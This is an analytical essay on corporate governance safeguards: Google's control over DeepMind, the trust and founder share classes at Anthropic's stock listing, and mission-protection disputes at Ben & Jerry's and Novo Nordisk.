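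Google may have been unlucky, since almost any panel with a wide range of political views will upset someone. But it had chosen the members without first getting its own employees to accept them. Google planned for the council to serve through 2019, but the members had no legal right to finish that term. Google could therefore end the council as soon as it embarrassed the company, which an outside body will sometimes do just by doing its job.

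### Who oversees Google DeepMind now

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google did not appoint a new chief executive for the unit (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Hassabis told staff he was stepping back from daily management to focus on "the big picture" (Axios, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*). Pichai said in a memo carried by Euronext that he and Hassabis had been discussing such a role for a long time.

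Three DeepMind engineers saw the change as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend" (Nolan, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026). A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in its research.

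That autonomy lasts only as long as Google's leaders want it to. Pichai can replace Kavukcuoglu without asking any independent director of DeepMind. Alphabet's board can replace Pichai, but Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin can replace the board, because together they have long held a majority of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Alphabet is also a conventional corporation, so its directors owe their duty to it and its stockholders. On the day Hassabis changed roles, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to start a public benefit corporation. He told The New York Times that it might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests.

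Google can still reasonably argue that a unit inside a large company is accountable enough. Alphabet has an experienced board, audited accounts and a great deal to lose if an AI product causes a disaster. Its reviewers can see confidential plans that Huppert's panel could not. Alphabet can also replace a unit's leader without the company collapsing. Its shares fell by only about 5% on the day Hassabis and Dean announced their moves, whereas OpenAI nearly lost most of its staff when its board dismissed Altman.

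This case is fairly strong for risks that would cost Alphabet money. It is weaker when a decision profits Alphabet but puts other people at risk, because everyone with the power to stop it ultimately answers to the same company. In 2018, after protests over a defense contract, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees asked Pichai to reconsider, and Alex Turner, a researcher on DeepMind's safety team, resigned over the deal. Some London staff began campaigning for a union. Google declined to recognize it voluntarily but offered talks through a conciliation service.

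An independent DeepMind might still have signed the same deal. OpenAI signed a similar one even though a nonprofit controls its business, and so did several conventional companies. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, refused to drop its restrictions. A separate board would have given DeepMind the power to refuse, but whether it did so would have depended on the directors.

Hassabis seems to want more outside supervision than Google provides. Three weeks before he changed roles, he called for a U.S.-led watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown across the industry if dangers grew (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). Such a watchdog would also bind Google's rivals, so it would not put DeepMind at a disadvantage, as a strict internal board might.

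### What an owner's promise is worth

Even a signed agreement is hard to enforce against an owner. If Google broke a contract with DeepMind, DeepMind's directors would decide whether to sue, and Google could replace them. The founders could sue if they had signed the contract personally, but they would struggle to put a monetary value on the loss of an ethics board. British law on shadow directors is little help, because under the Companies Act a parent company does not owe a subsidiary the general duties of a director merely because the subsidiary's directors usually follow its instructions.

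Without a court to enforce it, the promise depends on whether breaking it would cost the owner more than keeping it. Let G be what the owner gains by breaking the promise, L the yearly cost of lost trust, for example from researchers who quit, and r the interest rate at which the owner discounts future losses. If the cost continues indefinitely, an owner who cares only about money keeps the promise as long as

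L/r > G.

With made-up figures of $100 million a year for L and 10% for r, the owner does better by keeping the promise as long as control of the laboratory is worth less than $1 billion to it. Control may have been worth less than that in 2014, when DeepMind had no significant products. As AI became more valuable, G rose, which gave the owner more reason to break the promise just as the promise became more important. L also rose because researchers became more valuable, but probably by much less.

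Secrecy made this worse by lowering L. If outsiders didn't know who sat on the ethics board or what it was supposed to decide, they couldn't tell if Google ignored it, and few people would quit in protest. DeepMind's founders knew, but once they had sold their shares, they could put pressure on Google mainly by leaving. Suleyman left DeepMind for Google in 2019 and later co-founded Inflection, with no visible effect on the talks.

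DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before they signed the sale. They could have asked Google to let an outside body elect some of DeepMind's directors through a special voting share. Or they could have asked Google to give such a body the right to sue, which Ben & Jerry's obtained for its independent board when Unilever bought the company in 2000. Google might have refused or offered less money, but the founders would then have learned in 2014 how much independence it would allow.

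## Anthropic's trust and its founders' voting share

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, lets an outside body elect a majority of its directors. That body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds a special voting share, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. DeepMind's founders could have asked Google to give an outside body this kind of power in 2014. Anthropic's seven co-founders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, control a separate special share that carries a majority of the votes on most other matters. Unlike Altman's informal, secret promise to Brockman and Sutskever, the agreement among Anthropic's founders is in writing, and the company filed it with the US securities regulator in October 2026.

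### The trust before the stock market listing

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023. The company is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors must weigh that purpose against profit, but investors normally elect them. Anthropic wanted to give directors a reason to balance the two properly "at key junctures", when its decisions could affect people far outside the company.

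*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as a purpose trust under Delaware law. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue the trustees, but a purpose trust does not, so someone else needs the right to enforce it. Anthropic gave that right to itself and to groups of stockholders who had owned enough shares for long enough. It did not give the right to members of the public, though the trust is meant to benefit them.

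The trust's power was meant to grow as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, from electing one of five directors to electing two and eventually three. The trustees also get advance notice of certain major decisions, so they can raise the matter with the directors they elected before it is too late. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example of such a decision.

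The trust was slow to use its rights. Longterm Wiki, a reference website, dates the last step to November 2024. By then the trust had chosen only one director, Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent. It added Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, joined in February 2026. Anthropic's announcement did not mention the trust, but loops inferred by elimination that the trust had appointed him. On April 14, 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board, which had grown to seven.

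That majority lasted 38 days. Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust, noted that Kreps stepped down on May 22. This left three directors from the trust, along with Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The trust had still not filled the seat in early October. Under the charter at the time, according to loops, the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. So for more than four months, Dario Amodei had the casting vote on ordinary business even though the trust had the right to a majority.

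Early critics worried more that stockholders could override the trust. Anthropic had said that large enough majorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it didn't say how large. Critics pointed out that nobody could judge this failsafe without knowing the required majorities, and that a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough stock to use it. Others replied that somebody should be able to check the trustees' power.

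The voting thresholds for changing the trust emerged later from Anthropic's charter. According to Longterm Wiki, one route required the approval of holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock. The other required 85% of the total votes, starting a year after the trust's powers had fully phased in, so anyone with a little over 15% could then have blocked a change by that route. In a paper covered by Fortune (2026), Idan Reiter and Harvard professor Jesse Fried found that before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors.

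By October 2026 the charter had changed again, and loops found nothing in it that let other stockholders override the trust. He concluded that any such mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement, which he urged Anthropic to publish.

### Five classes of stock

In August 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes, partly to insulate them from pressure from outside shareholders. The founders had no extra votes before then. In September the company asked its shareholders to approve the plan, and on October 26 it filed the details with the regulator. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement and the founders' agreement among the attached documents. Loops had asked for the trust agreement 19 days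 earlier.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
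| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Classes T and F consist of a single share each, but they carry votes on different matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that Class T carries the power to choose most of the directors, while Class F carries the power to decide the questions that go to stockholders generally, including who fills the remaining seats.

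Anthropic completed the stock market listing on November 20, selling 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The main terms had not changed since October. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), an account of the final prospectus, reports the same 50.1% voting share for the founders and says that the trust fills four of the seven board seats and the general vote fills three. It adds that the trust needs an additional approval for one of its four seats, so it can fill only three by itself.

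The founders' votes no longer depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), or roughly 1.4% of the company based on the filing's figures. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They can do so and still keep their 50.1% of the votes, and Anthropic can't dilute that voting share by issuing more stock.

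### Two stockholder votes

The seven founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They own the Class F share through a limited liability company, and a majority of them decides how to vote it. If no majority agrees, its votes generally split in proportion to the Class A votes.

Suppose stockholders vote on a proposal to publish more of Anthropic's safety tests. Four founders, who together own less than 6% of the company, support it, and the other three oppose it. The founders' whole 50.1% voting share goes in favour. Even if every Class A share is cast against the proposal, including those of the three opposing founders, it passes by 50.1% to 49.9%.

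Now suppose three founders support the proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. Nobody has the four votes needed to direct the Class F share, so it follows the Class A holders. If 60% of the Class A votes are in favour, the total in favour is

0.6 × 49.9 + 0.6 × 50.1 = 60%.

The result is the same as if Class F didn't exist. The founders still have some influence as ordinary stockholders because their own Class A shares count towards the 60%. Dario Amodei has rather more influence than the others. Rijo reports that two charities that own Anthropic stock have given him irrevocable proxies to vote their shares.

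Seven founders cannot tie on a yes-or-no question if none abstains. Ties will become possible as founders leave the LLC, and the number of people needed to control the general vote will also change.

| Founders left in the LLC | Founders needed to direct the 50.1% |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| Fewer than 3 for 90 days | The Class F share ends |

With three founders left, two people could outvote all the other stockholders. If the three included Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are brother and sister, those two could do it. Control would be shared more widely than at Meta, where one man has the majority of votes, but among far fewer people than the seven founders. Once the Class F share ends, the Class A holders will elect the three directors that the trust doesn't choose. The trust's share has no end date.

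### Who could dismiss Dario Amodei

If all seven directors vote, the four the trust elected can dismiss Dario Amodei even if the other three object. The founders couldn't undo this the way Zuckerberg could at Meta, because their 50.1% voting share lets them replace only three directors.

If the trust's directors wanted to keep him and the trustees did not, the trustees could replace the directors. The trust had four trustees and one vacancy at the time of the listing, so three trustees would presumably be enough to do this. But if they couldn't get the additional approval for one of the four board seats, they would have only three votes on the board and would need to persuade another director.

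An empty seat can protect the chief executive just as well. Between late May and early October, three of the board's six directors were the trust's. If all six had attended a meeting about dismissing Dario Amodei, the motion would have needed four votes, so the trust's directors could not have passed it without Razavi or one of the Amodeis. Dario Amodei's conflict of interest would presumably have kept him from using his casting vote, but a tied motion fails anyway. The trust's delay in replacing Kreps may have had ordinary causes, but it meant that for several months the directors from outside the company's management and investors could not have removed him on their own.

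Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, is also Anthropic's president, one of its seven founders and the chief executive's sister. The trust's directors don't need her vote, but a chair normally has a large say over when a board meets and what it discusses, so these directors would need to be able to call a meeting and hire a lawyer without going through her. She would also be an obvious person to run the company in an emergency, which makes it harder to plan for her brother's departure without involving her. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, treats it as a "controlled company" because the founders hold a majority of the general vote. Anthropic is therefore exempt from the exchange's requirement that most directors be independent, though it can choose to meet it.

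The trustees have even less direct contact with the business than the directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. Anthropic's filing supports only a narrow version of this. According to Popular AI, the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, so they can act only through advice and their choice of directors. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they have strong formal authority over the board, but they probably learn most of what they know about the chief executive from the people they are supposed to oversee. The advance notices help with a few large decisions but wouldn't help much with a question like the one OpenAI's board faced in 2023, whether the chief executive was telling the directors the truth.

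No conflict between the trust and Dario Amodei has become public. Nobody outside the company knows how well informed the trustees are, or whether they would go through with a dismissal that most of the staff opposed.

### How founders and employees could overrule the trust

The founders can't take away the trust's power with their 50.1% alone, since the general vote does not decide who fills the trust's seats. They would also struggle to rewrite the charter. Under Delaware law, a charter amendment starts with the board, where the trust's directors should have a majority. A class of stock also votes separately on any amendment that would harm its special rights, and the trust holds all of Class T. The charter that loops examined in October also expressly required consent from the trust and from supermajorities of several other classes to convert the trust's share into ordinary stock.

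The founders therefore need the employees' agreement to overrule the trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the October filing, concludes that the two groups can do so together. The employees' formal say comes from the new Class E stock, which carries votes only on certain limited matters. The founders can't hold this stock, so they can't provide the employees' agreement themselves. Outside investors apparently have no part in the decision. This is a large change from the earlier rules, under which the critics mainly feared that big investors would combine to remove the trust.

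If the trust's four directors dismissed Dario Amodei and most of the staff wanted him back, employees could join the founders in overruling the trust, and a new board majority could then reappoint him. OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023 and had to threaten to leave. A dismissal at Anthropic would therefore last only if a majority of the founders or enough of the employees accepted it. To direct the Class F share, Dario Amodei needs the support of three of the other six founders, one of whom is his sister.

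Employees would also have a reason to stay and vote. Rijo reports that holders lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival. If Anthropic's staff moved together to another AI developer, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do, they would give up their formal say in who controls Anthropic. However, the damage to the company would probably matter more to the board than the lost votes.

Whether this override is a good idea depends on whom one expects to be right in a dispute. The trustees choose their own successors and can serve any number of one-year terms. Without an override, five people could run the company badly for decades and nobody could remove them. Employees are a sensible group to ask because many understand the technology and would notice a dangerous decision early. But they also own shares, work for the chief executive and may be loyal to him. OpenAI's employees had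 the same reasons for wanting Altman back. Requiring an outside body to consent to the override would better protect against a popular chief executive who had done something wrong.

### Protection from investors

Anthropic defends the structure first as protection against pressure from outside shareholders. After a listing, a fund can buy shares, demand higher profits and campaign for new directors. At Anthropic, the fund would not succeed without the founders' support because Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to a warning in the filing.

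There is some evidence that investors do well under such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes, so these companies may have done better because they were more promising, not because of their share structure. Ritter's data also measure returns, which are weak evidence of whether a company keeps to a public mission.

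The trust already limited what investors could do. Even without the founders' Class F share, investors could not have elected a majority of the board or forced a sale of the company, because Delaware law requires the board as well as the stockholders to approve a merger. The founders' share therefore adds less protection against investors than its 50.1% vote suggests. It also lets the founders veto a merger that the trust's directors want. If the trustees concluded that Anthropic should combine with a safer rival, four founders could block the merger.

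The best argument for the founders' share is that it protects the trust. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could have ended the trust. Now investors can't win even an ordinary vote without the founders, who created the trust. This protection depends on the founders' continued support, so the danger to the trust now comes from them rather than from investors. That is an improvement if their commitment to the mission outlasts a typical shareholder's patience. Musk offered OpenAI's other founders a similar assurance in 2017, and they did not believe him. However, Anthropic's founders must for now act as a group of four or more, and they have never had the power to choose most of the directors.

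None of this protects Anthropic from its suppliers, which can have influence without votes, as Microsoft did over OpenAI in November 2023. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.4%, both in non-voting Class N shares, according to Zinner. But Anthropic also buys large amounts of computing from such companies, and about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due within a year. Some suppliers' contracts determine when it can draw financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner cautioned that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

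### Who the trustees are

The trustees' lack of a financial interest is an advantage. Anthropic points out that they hold no equity and are independent of its management and investors. If dismissing Anthropic's chief executive halved its share price, the trustees would lose nothing. In the same situation, the OpenAI Foundation could lose tens of billions of dollars that it might have spent on its mission. However, Anthropic has set up a public benefit fund with about 5% of its shares, so a fall in its share price would also leave less money for good causes.

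Critics are more concerned about what the trustees know. Anthropic's filing describes them as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The first group, in 2023, included Paul Christiano, who left the trust in 2024 and is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Of the original five, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still there at the time of the listing. The other trustees by then were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. Stubbs joined in October. At the time, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put growing pressure on the whole structure.

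None of the four made their name in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, thought foreign policy and economic disruption were well represented but the danger of losing control of AI less so. He noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so at least one trustee takes that danger seriously. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

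The trustees' lack of a background in alignment research may matter less than it seems. Experience of running large institutions is probably more useful for deciding whether a chief executive has misled the board, and the trustees can ask researchers for advice. A research background matters more in a dispute about whether a model is safe to release, because the trustees would have to choose between experts, most of whom work for the company. The directors they have appointed, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, also come from general business, not alignment research. The trustees could easily have filled the trust's empty seat with someone like Christiano.

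High turnover makes the problem worse. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026 and had left by October. Trustees who stay for less than a year can hardly get to know a company whose technology changes every few months. Even able trustees start with less information than the managers, and usually much less than founders who have been there since 2021.

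Disclosure has improved a good deal, partly because US law requires a company that sells shares to the public to explain who controls it. Investors and critics can now read the agreements instead of guessing at their contents as loops did. Anthropic has also published a *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which ends with a commentary from the trust, and promises to publish a report every year. In her foreword, Daniela Amodei wrote that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take" the company's progress towards its purpose "on faith".

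Mowshowitz also thought the filing played down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By his reading, the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Its position, in Mowshowitz's summary of the filing, is that slowing down does no good unless the whole industry does it.

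There are at least three possible reasons the trustees did not prevent the February decision. They may have agreed with Anthropic that a company that pauses alone only falls behind less careful rivals. They may have objected in private and lost the argument. Or they may have thought the matter too small to justify replacing directors, which is their only strong power. Trustees who can replace the board but cannot veto individual decisions will probably let through many that they dislike, because each one alone is a poor reason to replace the board.

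## Ben & Jerry's and Novo Nordisk: mission safeguards tested outside AI

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has not yet had a public conflict with the company's chief executive, but two older safeguards have been through serious ones. Since 2000, a contract has given an independent board authority over the social mission of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. At Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, a foundation holds most of the votes. Both companies changed their chief executive in 2025, and most of their directors left within a year. The directors who left Ben & Jerry's were the ones guarding its mission, while at Novo Nordisk the foundation replaced the directors.

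### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978. In April 2000 its board approved an offer from the consumer goods company Unilever that valued Ben & Jerry's at $326 million (Unilever, 2000). The merger agreement, which Cohen filed in court with his *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022), gave Ben & Jerry's an 11-member board after the sale. Seven members were independent directors, who would choose their own successors. A company called Meadowbrook Lane named two members, Unilever named one, and the chief executive held the last seat.

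Unilever gave up a sole shareholder's usual power to replace the whole Ben & Jerry's board. It promised to elect whomever the independent directors chose for their seats, and to remove an independent director only at the written request of a majority of them.

The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for protecting the brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if a majority reasonably found that this would harm the essential integrity of the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and made the final decision on the annual business plan.

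The board's say over the chief executive was much weaker. Unilever appointed and dismissed the chief executive and set their pay, after "good faith consultation" with a committee of Cohen and Greenfield, or of directors who took their places. The board did have the main say over the part of top executives' bonuses that depended on social performance. A chief executive who sided with the board against Unilever could therefore earn a better bonus but still be dismissed by Unilever.

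This arrangement seems to have worked for about two decades. According to the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief filed jointly by the company's charity, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, and the independent directors, the board kept a Vermont factory from closing and resisted cheaper ingredients. The brief also quotes Ronald Soiefer, once Unilever's chief counsel, on the board's permanence: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

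### The disputes over Israel, Gaza and Trump

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Its board had decided this a year earlier, but Unilever had not acted on the decision. JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott* reported that, in a later case brought by Unilever's investors, a federal judge found that Unilever had kept operational control over whether the boycott happened.

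In 2022 Unilever sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business without the board's consent to Avi Zinger, who already made the ice cream there. Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted five to two to sue, with Unilever's two appointees opposed. According to TRENDS MENA, a court refused to block sales in the Israeli settlements. The two sides settled the lawsuit that December. Unilever promised to respect the board's primary responsibility for the mission and to pay for human rights work and Palestinian farming.

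The independent directors sued again in November 2024. They said Unilever had blocked a call for a ceasefire in Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board. They later added that the company had barred a post for the January 2025 presidential inauguration because the post mentioned Donald Trump. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and said it had made "concerted efforts" to resolve the issues with the board (Fortune, 2025).

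Unilever also argued that the social mission must stay nonpartisan, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). The articles of incorporation attached to the merger agreement give this some support, as they describe the mission as "progressive, nonpartisan". The directors answered that Ben & Jerry's had criticised presidents of both parties for four decades. Both readings are plausible, and the founders could have avoided much of the argument by specifying who decides whether a statement is partisan.

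### The removal of Dave Stever

Dave Stever, the chief executive, had worked at Ben & Jerry's for more than 30 years, starting as a tour guide. The directors allege that in February 2024 Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice cream business, told him to fix his board: "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." They also say Stever's performance review criticised him for repeatedly giving in to the board.

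According to the directors, Unilever told them on March 3, 2025 that it intended to replace Stever within days. They say Unilever had been considering the move for months but gave them four days to respond, refused to give them the documents they needed, and announced its decision before the consultation committee existed. If so, it is hard to call the process good faith consultation.

Unilever disputes this account. It said that it had tried to consult the directors, who refused to engage, and that Stever resigned voluntarily. Both claims can be true only if he resigned after learning that Unilever wanted him gone, or if Unilever was consulting about a removal that never became necessary.

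Even full consultation with the committee would not have saved Stever, because Unilever could still have dismissed him afterwards. The directors' complaint is about a procedure that might have delayed his departure and made it more embarrassing. His successor, Jochanan Senf, came from Unilever.

Greenfield left Ben & Jerry's in September 2025 after 47 years, saying that Unilever had stifled the brand's independence to speak on social issues (Chapman, *Jerry of Ben & Jerry's quits, claiming Unilever has destroyed 'independence'*, 2025). Cohen has campaigned to separate the brand from its owner. The owner replied that Ben & Jerry's was still a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum*, 2026).

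### New rules under Magnum

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, with ter Kulve as chief executive. The directors said Magnum had told investors that the spin-off would not change how Ben & Jerry's was governed. Within about ten days it introduced new rules for directors, including a nine-year limit on service that counted years already served. The limit ended the terms of three directors, among them the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January six of the eight directors had gone, and the other two were both linked to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

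The independent directors had never asked in writing for anyone's removal. They argue that declaring a director ineligible amounts to removing them, and that Magnum cannot use bylaws to cancel a contract. Magnum said its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement and standard corporate governance", ARY News reported. The merger agreement set no nine-year limit, though such limits are common for independent directors because long service can make people too comfortable. The directors also say most of those Magnum removed had served for less than nine years. Those directors would have lost their seats under other requirements, such as a new code of conduct they had to sign.

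Magnum also says Mittal was "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation and says they set out to discredit her for supporting Palestinian rights. Even if Magnum's allegations are true, the 2000 agreement required it to persuade a majority of the independent directors to remove her. It could have shown them its evidence and asked for a vote.

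In August 2026, Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors for its independent board and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, while its spokesperson said the appointments complied with the merger agreement. The foundation says it will suspend operations on December 31 unless it wins back its funding in court (*Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum*, Vermont Business Magazine, 2026). Magnum calls the foundation's account a "mischaracterization".

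The dispute has not obviously hurt sales. Ben & Jerry's grew by 9% in the first nine months of 2026, according to *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026). Sales might have grown faster without the dispute, but Magnum has little sign so far that customers will punish it.

### The August 2026 ruling

In the latest ruling, on August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, according to *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026). He held that the merger agreement's "plain meaning" did not let the independent directors or the foundation sue on the company's behalf. Two claims over missed payments survived in full, and the directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules under which they lost their seats. None of the surviving claims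 concerns Stever's removal.

The merger agreement lets a director sue over a removal and a rejected candidate sue over an appointment, but it names nobody who can enforce the board's veto or its right to be consulted about the chief executive. Those rights belong to Ben & Jerry's as a company, which Unilever owned. The directors argued that Unilever would therefore have to sue itself to enforce them, and after Castel's ruling that is roughly the case. The chief executive could in theory sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, but the parent company can dismiss him.

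The right to sue that Ben & Jerry's directors obtained in 2000 was thus much narrower than their authority, and it protected their board seats better than their actions as directors.

### How a foundation controls Novo Nordisk

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital and has about 77% of the votes. The company has two kinds of share. The A shares, all of which belong to the foundation's holding company, make up about 24% of the capital and carry ten times as many votes as B shares of the same size. The foundation also owns B shares worth about 4% of the capital. Counting one vote for each percentage point of B shares and ten for each point of A shares, the foundation has

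(24 × 10 + 4) / (24 × 10 + 76) = 244/316 ≈ 77%.

The foundation's articles forbid it to sell the A shares, so no bidder can buy control of the company. The foundation's purposes are to give the business a stable base and to support science and humanitarian causes. It is the company's controlling owner, so it does not need a contract with the owner.

In May 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, its chief executive since 2017, would leave. The company had been losing market share in obesity drugs to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its shares had fallen by more than half since mid-2024. It said the board and Jørgensen had agreed on his departure, and gave the foundation's wishes as one of the reasons. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had run Novo Nordisk before Jørgensen, began attending the company's board meetings as an observer. In July the board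 chose Mike Doustdar, who ran the company's international business, as the new chief executive.

The foundation then sought a major change to the board itself. The chair, Helge Lund, and his colleagues proposed a smaller one, adding a few directors with new skills while keeping some continuity. On October 21 Novo Nordisk announced that the two sides could not agree and that Lund and six other directors would step down. At a special shareholders' meeting 24 days later, on November 14, the foundation used its votes to make Sørensen chair and elect a new group of directors.

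Novo Nordisk's foundation was in a stronger position than OpenAI's nonprofit board, which also controlled a valuable business but failed to replace its chief executive in 2023. Investors were already unhappy with Jørgensen, so his departure was likely to do much less harm. The company had an internal successor, and no rival had offered to hire its whole staff. If Lund's board had resisted, the foundation could have outvoted all the other shareholders.

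### The complaint about the foundation

Critics said the foundation had overridden the independent directors. Companies appoint such directors partly to protect the other shareholders, who at Novo Nordisk owned about 72% of the capital. Seven directors left because they disagreed with the foundation, and the foundation's chairman took over the board. The other shareholders together had only 23% of the votes, too few to block him.

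Sørensen defended replacing the old board by saying it had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market. He may well have been right, but he was not impartial. He had led the company for 16 years, and as the foundation's chair since 2018 he had watched the same market without replacing the board sooner. He was expected to chair the company's board for two or three years while it looked for a successor.

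The foundation did nothing underhand, and investors could have read about its voting power before they bought B shares. Magnum's case is different because Unilever had promised not to remove the independent directors. But Lund's departure shows that formal independence does little to protect a director. He had no ties that would bias him towards the foundation, but he could keep his seat only as long as the foundation agreed with him.

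The episode is also a limited test of a mission safeguard, because the foundation acted when the business was doing badly, and for that reason, as an ordinary controlling shareholder might have done. The foundation is not known to have dismissed a chief executive who was making a lot of money while neglecting its wider purposes, which is the harder case for an AI developer.

### Research on foundation-owned companies

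Denmark has many foundation-owned companies like Novo Nordisk, including the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied them for decades. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues compared foundation-owned companies with other Danish companies. The foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less, and changed managers and owners less often.

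The survival result is encouraging, but some of it may arise because founders usually donate a business after it has succeeded. If half of all new companies failed within ten years, and founders gave only companies older than that to foundations, every foundation-owned company would have survived its first decade even if the foundations had done nothing to help. Foundations also rarely sell their companies, so fewer disappear through takeovers, but that doesn't mean the companies are better run.

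Low turnover among managers is even harder to interpret. It may mean that a patient owner is giving a good chief executive time to finish a ten-year project, or that a passive owner is keeping a bad one because no outside investor can force a change.

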